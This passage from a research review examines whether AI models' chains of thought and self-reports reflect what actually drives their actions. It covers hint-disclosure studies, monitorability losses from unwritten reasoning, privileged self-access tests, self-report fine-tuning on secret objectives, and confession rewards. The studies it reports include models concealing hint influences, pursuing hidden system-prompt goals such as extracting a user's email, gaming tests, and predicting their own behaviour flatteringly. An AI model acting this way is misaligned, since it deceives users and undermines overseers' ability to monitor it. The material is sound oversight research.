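Reinforcement learning improved the sideways accuracy of the path most reliably when it also improved the reasoning. But the path often improved even when the reasoning was no better, or when the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which seems right given 200 samples split among several categories.

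They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to detect contradictions between the image, the reasoning and the path. It checks five links, such as whether the justification fits the manoeuvre and whether the path carries out that manoeuvre. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled its training data. On 100 sampled cases, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

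The driving model's reward combines the critic's judgment with the accuracy of the path:

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c(u, v) + r_{\text{format}}$$

ADE is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human's, and $c(u,v)$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that two linked parts are consistent. The last term rewards the required layout. Because of the logarithm, one clear contradiction lowers the reward more than several minor doubts do. A link with probability 0.9 lowers it by about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 lowers it by about 4.6.

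The model's training data came from drives in the United States, and its test data came from drives in Germany. Here "consistent" means that Gemini judged all five links to have passed.

| Training reward | Average distance from the human's path (m) | Consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accuracy of the path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with a reference explanation and path | 4.28 | 57.5% |
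| Dependence of the path on the text | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Accuracy of the path plus the critic | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training on path accuracy alone, and by 4 points compared with the reward for agreeing with a reference. The paths became slightly less accurate. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final outputs, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

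As Foutter and colleagues explain, consistency between the plan and the reasoning can't establish that the plan came from the reasoning. In ordinary driving, the planner that extrapolates from past motion always produces a path that agrees with the text, so it passes every check without using the text. The critic can't detect this because it receives only the observation, the text and the path, and no information about how the model produced them.

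They prove that a model satisfying their strict equation would always be consistent, so an inconsistent output is evidence of a bypass. The proof also assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before. If a model always steered right after writing "left", the critic would reject its path as inconsistent, even though the path depended entirely on the text and there was no bypass.

The model can increase its reward in two ways. It can change its paths to follow its text, or change its text to describe the paths it would have planned anyway. Both remove contradictions, but only the first makes the reasoning affect the action.

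One reward in the table directly targets dependence. It is higher when the model's path is more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. Using this reward barely changed consistency compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but it may still have changed dependence, which the consistency score doesn't measure. Replacing the trained models' reasoning, as Song and colleagues did, would help show whether it did.

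*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement between a robot's instructions and its movements. One part of the robot's model writes a short instruction, such as "move the green circle near to the green star", and another turns it into eight steps of movement. A separately trained scorer ranks several pairs of instructions and movements by how well they match the scene and each other. Training makes the first part more likely to write the instruction from the highest-ranked pair and less likely to write the one from the lowest-ranked pair.

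This training changes only the part that writes. The part that controls movement also receives the camera image and the user's original request, and it depends on the written instruction exactly as much as before. Wulff and colleagues call a good match "grounding", but a good match makes a report more accurate without necessarily making it more grounded in the sense used here.

### Responses to rare hazards

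Foutter and colleagues expected reasoning to matter most in rare situations, where past experience is a poor guide. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 driving scenes. They counted a success only when the reasoning identified the hazard, the path responded to it, and the two agreed.

Their model succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo in 4.6%, so they claim theirs is 1.6 times as responsive. Those percentages amount to about five scenes and three scenes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

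The separate scores for text and path are more informative. The model changed its path appropriately in 21 of 66 scenes (31.8%), but its reasoning correctly identified the hazard and gave a sensible response in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least nine scenes, the model chose an appropriate path without such reasoning. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, but the gap suggests that information from the image often influenced the action without passing through the written reasoning, even after training for consistency.

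### Hints in language models

A language model that reasons before answering can also reach its answer without relying on the reasoning it wrote. Researchers usually test this by adding hints to questions, much like the expert's opinion that Eftekharizadeh added, but they look for the hint in the chain of thought before the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counts only questions where the model switches to the hinted answer, and uses another language model to judge whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If the model switches on 50 questions and mentions the hint on 20 of them, its disclosure rate is 40%.

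Experiments with hints have found that models often leave out what influenced them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues as finding that a model's chain of thought can hide the factors that determined its answer. Training a model to reason at length may help. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more "faithful" than models without such training. That experiment used only hints about the user's beliefs, so the advantage may not extend to other kinds of hints.

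*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Whether it is faithful depends on how the hint affected the answer. The hint may have led the model to write arguments for the hinted answer, and those arguments then determined the model's choice. In that case the answer depends on the text, although the text omits why the model wrote those arguments. Or the hint may have affected the answer directly, so that the model would have chosen the same answer whatever it wrote.

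The rate of disclosure is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers could remove the hint from the question, keep the chain of thought written with the hint, and have the model answer again. If the model still chose the hinted answer, the text alone would be enough to carry the hint's influence. If it returned to its original answer, the hint must have acted at least partly by another route.

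A model can leave out something that affects its answer even when a problem is too hard for it to solve without writing. Such problems would seem to reduce the opportunity for a bypass, because the model must use its text, but it may use the text for only part of the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), language models diagnosed patients in cases too difficult for them to solve without a chain of thought. The patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnosis, but the models almost never mentioned that influence.

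A patient's sex can be a legitimate reason for a diagnosis, since some diseases are more common in one sex. But because the chain of thought did not mention it, a doctor reading the text could not tell how much it affected the diagnosis. The model may have used the text to work through the symptoms while the patient's sex affected the answer directly, or the patient's sex may have led the model to emphasise different symptoms.

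### Reasoning that models do not write down

The range of problems that require written reasoning is also shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

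A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still use them when it does write them out. But it doesn't have to, so a correct answer after a sensible chain of thought is weaker evidence that the model needed those steps.

Some models reason in a few internal states, called latent chain of thought, instead of in writing. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared ways to detect whether such models and ordinary ones had relied on a hint in maths and question-answering tasks. The detectors included probes and methods that turn the internal states back into text.

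Success depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internal state the detector could use than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. One relevant property was how tightly a task's correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. In a maths problem, for example, an answer copied from a hint may be hard to support with valid steps, while a vaguer question allows a plausible argument for almost any answer.

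## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider can

If shared weights give a model's reports access to what drives its behaviour, the model should describe itself better than another model trained on the same evidence about it. Researchers can test this from the models' outputs alone, whereas measuring attribution similarity requires the network's weights.

The idea of privileged access comes from the philosophy of mind. In an example from *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), you can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. Other people have to go by what you do and say. A language model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data cannot.

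A model can report accurately on itself without knowing more than an outsider could. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how random its output is. A model can correctly report a high temperature by noticing how wild its own writing is, but anyone who reads the writing can do the same. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. They therefore reserve "introspection" for processes that are more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* does not require this advantage for a process to count as introspection.

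A grounded report can be no more accurate than an outsider's. If the trading network reports the merger that made it buy the stock, an outsider that has learned to recognise the same signs could report it just as well. Failure to beat the outsider is therefore weak evidence against grounding, but a more accurate report suggests that the network is drawing on something the outsider could not learn from the examples.

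### How the test works

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the test for language models. It has four steps.

1. Ask a model many ordinary questions, such as which number comes next after 1, 4, 6, and record its answers.
2. Train the model to predict properties of those answers. For example, it must say whether its answer to the number question would be even or odd. Call the trained model $M_1$.
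3. Record how $M_1$ now answers the ordinary questions, and train a different model, $M_2$, to predict properties of those answers from the same number and mix of examples.
4. Ask both models about $M_1$'s answers to new kinds of question.

The self-advantage is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(M_1 \text{ about } M_1) - \text{accuracy}(M_2 \text{ about } M_1)$$

The questions are about a property of the model's answer, such as whether it is even, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply answer. Reporting a property requires a further step. Binder and colleagues suggest that $M_1$ may compute its answer internally and then use it to determine the property. They did not allow a chain of thought, so the model could not write the answer down first.

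The models were trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting properties of its own output rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, GPT-4o still did no better than that on some properties, such as the third word of its output.

The comparison with outsiders supported privileged access. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Binder and colleagues also checked that the outsider's lower accuracy was not due to having too few examples.

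In a second experiment, they trained $M_1$ to behave differently in some situations, which also shifted its behaviour in others. Its predictions followed the shift without new training on reports. But they had no such success with long outputs, such as stories.

### Other sources of a self-advantage

A model may win because it is a better predictor in general. Using a stronger outsider helps, but strength on ordinary benchmarks does not guarantee strength at this task. A safer design tests two models, A and B, on each other as well as on themselves. Suppose the accuracies are as follows:

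| | A about A | B about A | A about B | B about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is a better predictor | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Each has access to itself | 75 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

In both rows A beats B on questions about A. Averaging the self-advantages for the two targets separates the cases:

$$\frac{(70 - 60) + (60 - 70)}{2} = 0, \qquad \frac{(75 - 55) + (65 - 65)}{2} = 10$$

This average cancels differences in general ability and in how predictable each model is, but not the effect of similarity, which is harder to remove. Suppose two models learned English from different newspapers. One newspaper prints "co-operate", and its style guide recommends that spelling. The model trained on it writes "co-operate" and also calls it correct, while the other model does neither. Each model's statements about spelling match its own writing best, even if it learned the habit and the rule separately.

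The remedy is to use a nearly identical model as the outsider, for example one trained on the same text from a different random starting point. If the first model's reports fit the second model's behaviour as well as its own, they are not evidence of privileged access. But the more similar the two models are, the smaller any measured advantage can be. If they agree on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a model that predicted its own answers perfectly would also predict the other's correctly 95% of the time, so the largest possible gap is 5 points.

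Training a model to report on its behaviour can also change that behaviour. A model trained on records of its old behaviour may then describe how it used to behave. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by training the outsider on $M_1$'s behaviour after the change.

Even asking a model about its state can change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as their own happiness from 0 to 9 during conversations, and used probes to measure the same states internally. The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last response. In cases where the ratings and probe readings had a clear positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it, so the ratings partly reflected a state that the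 question had helped to create.

### Explaining internal computations

Binder and colleagues asked about outputs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model can also learn to describe what happens inside it. They used existing analysis methods to produce the correct answers, then trained models to give those answers in words. The questions covered three kinds of computation:

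- **Features.** Here a feature is a direction in the internal state. If one is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description is "city names". The explaining model receives the direction itself, inserted among its input as if it were a word.
- **Effects of internal changes.** The researchers run a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model must predict whether the output changes, and to what.
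- **Effects of parts of the input.** A multiple-choice question comes with a line such as "Hint: A". The explaining model must predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

For features, the target model was Llama 3.1 8B. The table's first score column measures how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions of features left out of training. The second measures how well descriptions of whole internal states predicted where those states would be active. Both scores are out of 100.

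| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Whole states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with matched states | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The model beat the unrelated Qwen and its own much larger relative, but not its close relatives. The larger relative, with 70 billion parameters, has a larger internal state, so it needs an extra layer to convert the target's directions into its own format. When Li and colleagues first trained that layer to match the two models' states, much of the gap closed (last row).

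So this advantage probably comes from using the same internal format. Every explaining model received the direction it had to describe, and a model whose own states have a similar format can read it more easily. This should help report heads on a shared backbone, which also have to read internal states. But the advantage does not come from information that only the target has, because a closely related model reads the states about as well.

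The advantage also reduced the training data needed. With 0.8% of the features (1,024 per layer), Llama reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

Qwen3 8B was the target for the other two kinds of question. It gave exactly the right answer about internal changes 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was much larger on hints, at 83.4% against 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% and 8.9%, so whatever access it had was of little use until it learned to report.

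The hint result is stronger evidence than the feature result because both models saw only text. Llama did 25 points worse even though it had no internal format to convert. However, Li and colleagues compared only these two models on hints. They did not test a close relative of Qwen, although using one would have removed Qwen's advantage on features.

All these tests used the original model as the target, not the copy trained to explain it. This kept the target fixed, but strictly speaking, the trained copy was describing the model as it was before that training.

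### Reports that follow a moving target

That raises the question of what a trained model describes when its behaviour has drifted away from its training labels. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used the same kind of question about hints, with this loss:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(e \mid q) + \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the correct explanation of the original model's behaviour and $q$ is the question about it. The second term measures how far the model's answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$ have drifted from those of the original model, $p_0$, and it slows that drift but does not stop it.

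For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it. The training label is then "removing the hint changes the answer to B." If the drifted model now answers B either way, the correct explanation of its behavior is "no change," so repeating the label would be wrong.

The training labels had always described the original model. But on new questions where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of stories (where the cue is whether the story is in the first person), and 63% for refusals of requests (where the cue is the user's stated role).

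This is strong evidence for a link between behaviour and report. The model was compared with its own earlier version, which is about as similar a model as one could find, and the training favoured that earlier version. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour had not simply become easier for any model to explain.

Tests of the model's internal state supported this result. Copying parts of that state from one prompt to another affected both the answer and the explanation, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in a model that was trained without the second term and whose explanations fitted the original behaviour better than its own.

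The labels could even come from a different model. The researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, although the correct explanations for the two models matched on only 53% of questions. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

The link between acting and reporting tolerates only a limited amount of label error. When the researchers controlled how often labels agreed with the model's current behaviour, the link appeared at 70% agreement and collapsed at 60%. Such a link would help with Christiano's problem because it lets reports become more accurate than some of their labels. But the label errors were unrelated to what a human judge would believe, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would also avoid learning a judge's systematic mistakes.

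In a further test, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them. The model then explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time, while a version that had not learned the answers did no better than chance. That is a striking result for reports without report training, but it is not a fair test of privileged access, because the outsider had never seen the new behaviour.

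### Explanations that help others predict

Another way to compare a model with outsiders is to ask whose explanations are more useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A separate model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

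$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

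| Models explained | Own explanation | Another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were more useful than outsiders' explanations in every family, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. But the outsiders' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what makes these explanations useful is a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. In accuracy, the advantage of a model's own explanations is roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

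Some of the advantage may come from chains of thought, which the models could use but the outsiders could not. Gemma 3, which doesn't write one, had the smallest advantage, though it was still positive. Unlike the outsiders in Binder and colleagues' study, these outsiders also hadn't been trained on the target's behaviour. Such training might close a gap of two or three points.

The average also includes some bad failures, with between 5% and 15% of explanations misleading all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

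### What models say about grammar

The most careful control for similarity comes from Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Their 21 open models included near-twins that differ only in the random seed. They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one of them grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

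$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other, $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$, comes from asking which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable. If model A has privileged access, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of an equally similar model B. In a simplified form, the researchers fitted

$$\text{corr}\big(\Delta_{\text{prompt}}^A, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^B\big) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{similarity}(A, B) + \gamma \cdot [A = B]$$

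where the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make $\gamma$ positive. They found no evidence that it was. The more similar two models were, the better the answers of one matched the probabilities of the other, but a model matched itself no better than it matched its near-twins. A second experiment, on predicting words, led to the same conclusion.

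The models were good at grammar by both measures, but the measures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that a model may use different knowledge to produce language than to answer questions about it.

This matters directly for Christiano's hope, and the test he proposed with French grammar was similar. The model's task is to produce text, and its answer to a question about grammar is a report about the world. The reports were mostly correct, but apparently not because they drew on the same knowledge as the task.

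The study is less decisive as a test of self-knowledge because its prompts were about English, not about what the model would write. A model that writes an odd construction and correctly calls it bad English is not wrong about itself. The models also had no training in reporting, and Binder and colleagues' models performed poorly without such training too.

### When outsiders catch up

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did train their models, and on a much wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent search a model's responses to real users for surprising behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said the line of code `randomNum(10, 2)` gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it gives numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the code's parameters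 from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

The researchers turned each such experiment into a yes-or-no question, in this case whether renaming the parameters would change the model's description. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen, and did the same with examples about Llama. For both targets, the outsider did as well as the model trained on examples about itself.

Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models. Giving it tools that read the target's activations, including activation oracles, did not help. Most of what anyone could predict was apparently visible in the conversation.

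These same two models showed a 25-point gap on hints in Li and colleagues' experiment. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues also found no self-advantage on hints with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Alternatively, a broader task may need more data, because both models have to learn the target's general habits before any private signal becomes useful. Drift in the target is a less likely explanation, because Qwen's predictions did not improve in a separate run where a penalty kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged during training.

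### Asking about general tendencies

Models show the least self-knowledge when they forecast how often they do something. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour such as cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. For the last of these, they measured how often a model gave in on each school or university subject, then asked it to predict those rates. The scores are correlations across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations.

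| Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
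| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. When it was shown the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20, while the average behaviour of the other models correlated with it at 0.37.

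Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02. Frontier models' reports from a description were not significantly better than those of smaller models.

A result like this means little if the models all behave alike, because there is then nothing private to know. The researchers estimated the share of behaviour that is specific to one model as

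$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the others', and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. With $r_{\text{pool}} = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the share is about 0.56. The estimates ran from 0.04 for ability in different subjects to 0.97 for agents that must follow a policy.

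On the two policy evaluations, where there was most to know, models' predictions about themselves scored higher (0.11 and 0.22) than predictions about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' predictions about themselves did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so even there the signal may not have been private to the model. The models also saw only the opening of each task, which may not reveal how a long interaction will go.

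The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. When models predicted harmful behaviour from a description, their predictions were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These results show some sign of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour already predicted, predictions made with the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with the remainder (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could reflect self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions.

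### Whether the kind of question explains the disagreement

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is that a network computes a single answer, and that answer's properties, in one pass through its layers, so training can connect a report to that computation. How often the model gives in to users, by contrast, is a pattern that exists only across many separate conversations. The network doesn't compute it anywhere, so training can at most teach the model a fact about it.

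| Experiment | What the model reports | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short answer | 17 points |
| Li and colleagues | The meaning of a feature | 6 points over Qwen, none over close relatives |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of an internal change | 10 points |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of a hint on one answer | 25 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for one decision | 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain |
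| Song and colleagues | Which sentence is better English | None beyond similarity |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of an edit on how often it does something | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it does something | 0.02 in correlation |

The results mostly fit this pattern. The same pair of models showed a large gap on questions about the next answer but none on questions about a rate over many full responses. Binder and colleagues' models failed on long outputs. Guo and colleagues found that the link was weakest for refusals, the only one of their three tasks in which they had to judge a whole written response instead of a short answer.

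Two results do not fit this pattern. Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage over an outsider on hints, which also concern a single answer. Song and colleagues found no sign that models can access the probability of a sentence, even though a network computes that probability when processing it. A lack of training in reporting may explain Song and colleagues' result, which concerned grammar, but it does not explain the result on hints.

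Atkinson and colleagues' model accurately reported general tendencies, such as a taste for noisy hotels, which might seem to make it another exception. But if the model stored each taste as a fact about the character, the tendency was available inside the network when it made the report, while a model's tendency to give in to users may not be. It would then matter whether the network computes or retrieves the quantity when someone asks, not how general the quantity is.

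Similarity could still explain the positive results. The advantage on features disappeared when models were compared with close relatives, and neither the 17-point nor the 25-point gap comes from a comparison with a nearly identical model. Guo and colleagues' result is harder to explain by similarity, but it compares two versions of a model's behaviour, not two models that learned from the same data.

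One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat the hint test with an outsider that differs from the target only in its random seed, counting only questions on which the two behave differently. They could then ask about rates over many full responses instead of the next answer, keeping the models and the amount of training the same. If the outsider does as well as the target on the hint test, similarity explains the advantage. If the target does better on the hint test but not on rates, the advantage comes from the kind of question.

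## Training a model to admit what it did

Training that rewards good results can also reward covering up bad ones, so a model that has cheated on a task may have an incentive to hide it, which most of the models in the last section did not. Researchers have therefore begun to reward honest admissions directly. These methods use shared weights for acting and reporting, so they can show what the sharing adds. But a model that rereads its own conversation may infer what it did from the text, as any other reader could.

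### Admitting factual errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a method called self-report fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, a user asks a school-level question, such as what to call the death of cells through injury or disease. The assistant answers correctly ("Necrosis") in half of the conversations and wrongly ("Apoptosis") in the rest. The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. The honest replies are easy to produce, because checking a fact settles whether the assistant should admit an error.

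In the tests, which were unrelated to school questions, a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) gave the model an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, the model booked travel for a group while steering them to American Airlines despite the higher price. In another, it tutored a user while trying to get their email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it was pursuing a secret objective.

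The original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely claimed one in at most 1% of cases. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 0 to 0.98. With follow-up questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

This training updates the model's ordinary weights on both of its replies, so it can change how the model acts. The fine-tuned model pursued hidden objectives as successfully as before, but it gave false answers to 39% of new school questions. It also became less obedient, following the system prompt in 61% of conflicts with a user's request, down from 72%. The order to keep the objective secret was also in the system prompt, so some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty.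 Li and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect.

The admissions are weak evidence of grounding because the objective is in the system prompt, which the model can still read when it answers. The model admitted the objective whether or not it had carried it out, so it was reporting its instructions, which may not be what drove its behaviour.

As a control, Li and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer questions about conversations that the original GPT-4.1 had conducted. It achieved an F1 score of 0.90 on the same question, so most of the result does not require the reporter to be the model that acted. However, the fine-tuned model recovered fewer details on one task and did worse when the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story. Li and colleagues do not know why. A harder test would use an objective the model had learned in training, so that no text in the conversation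 revealed it.

### Why the model also has to learn false answers

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 already answered the follow-up question correctly 99% of the time, which is a serious objection to reading this as training in honesty. Training a model to do what it already does should not make it more honest, so the effect must depend on the other half of the training, which teaches the model to give false answers in the first place.

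Li and colleagues' own experiments support this. When they trained only the admissions and supplied the false answers as context, detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. Training with an added instruction to answer falsely restored part of the effect.

They suggest that learning to give false answers also makes the model less truthful about them. Training on the false answers alone lowered the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. The full training would then correct this dishonesty, and the correction would carry over to other situations. If so, training on honest reports may do little unless it includes cases where the model would otherwise have reported dishonestly.

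Li and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the admissions used in training match the facts or the model's beliefs. They chose questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. One version of the training data matched the facts, so the model had to call its usual answer false. The other matched what the model apparently believed, so it had to call that answer true. Training on the factual version removed most of the transfer to hidden objectives, and training on the belief version restored much of it.

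This is encouraging for the honest translator, since the training worked better when it rewarded the model for reporting its own view. It also suggests that wrong labels could weaken the training, since people's mistakes in Christiano's hard cases would contradict the network's beliefs in the same way. Reversing 10% of the admissions in the original data also weakened the transfer.

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid causing more false answers by using mistakes GPT-4.1 already made. They chose questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the training used the model's own wrong answers, and the other used wrong answers it never gave. They call the second version "off-policy". The 2025 paper had called similar training "on-policy" because the model learns to produce those errors itself.

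Training the model on its own mistakes damaged its knowledge far less than training it on supplied errors. It got wrong 11% of the factual questions that the original model could answer, compared with 48% after training on supplied errors. But its honesty transferred poorly. In one test, the researchers gave the model a prepared answer and told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They then compared how often it admitted an error when the answer was wrong and when it was right. The difference was 48 percentage points after training on supplied errors and 5 after training on its own, no better than the original model. The gap between the two training methods was even larger on hidden objectives.

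Chaurasia and colleagues leave the cause open. The model may believe its own mistakes, so that admitting them would contradict its view. That would fit the earlier experiment with hard questions. But in a single small test, they compared mistakes the model made rarely with mistakes it made most of the time, and the results were nearly the same.

The paper concludes that the original recipe is suitable only for auditing, because a model that gets so many questions wrong has little other use. Developers would then use one model to act and a fine-tuned copy to answer questions about it, the arrangement that scored 0.90.

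### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to admit mistakes without teaching it to make them. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered a user, a system message prompts it to write a "confession". The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

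The confession reward still changes the weights that produce answers. It does not directly reward different answers, but it could change them as a side effect.

The training needs no labels showing whether the model really broke an instruction. The reward model judges the confession on the evidence it offers, and it can be fooled. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty can still be the easiest way to earn the reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession, and $q$ the probability that it accepts a false one. Honesty earns more on average whenever

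$$p > q$$

Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick that games the tests works 50% of the time, so the reward for the answer favours the trick. A confession that falsely denies the trick might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that used the trick can point to the line of code that does it, which is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, the model earns the most reward by cheating and then admitting it.

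The argument works only if the model can show the judge what it did. In the diamond example, the judge might be unable to check a report that the video is fake. Then $q$ could exceed $p$, and the reward would favour a human simulator.

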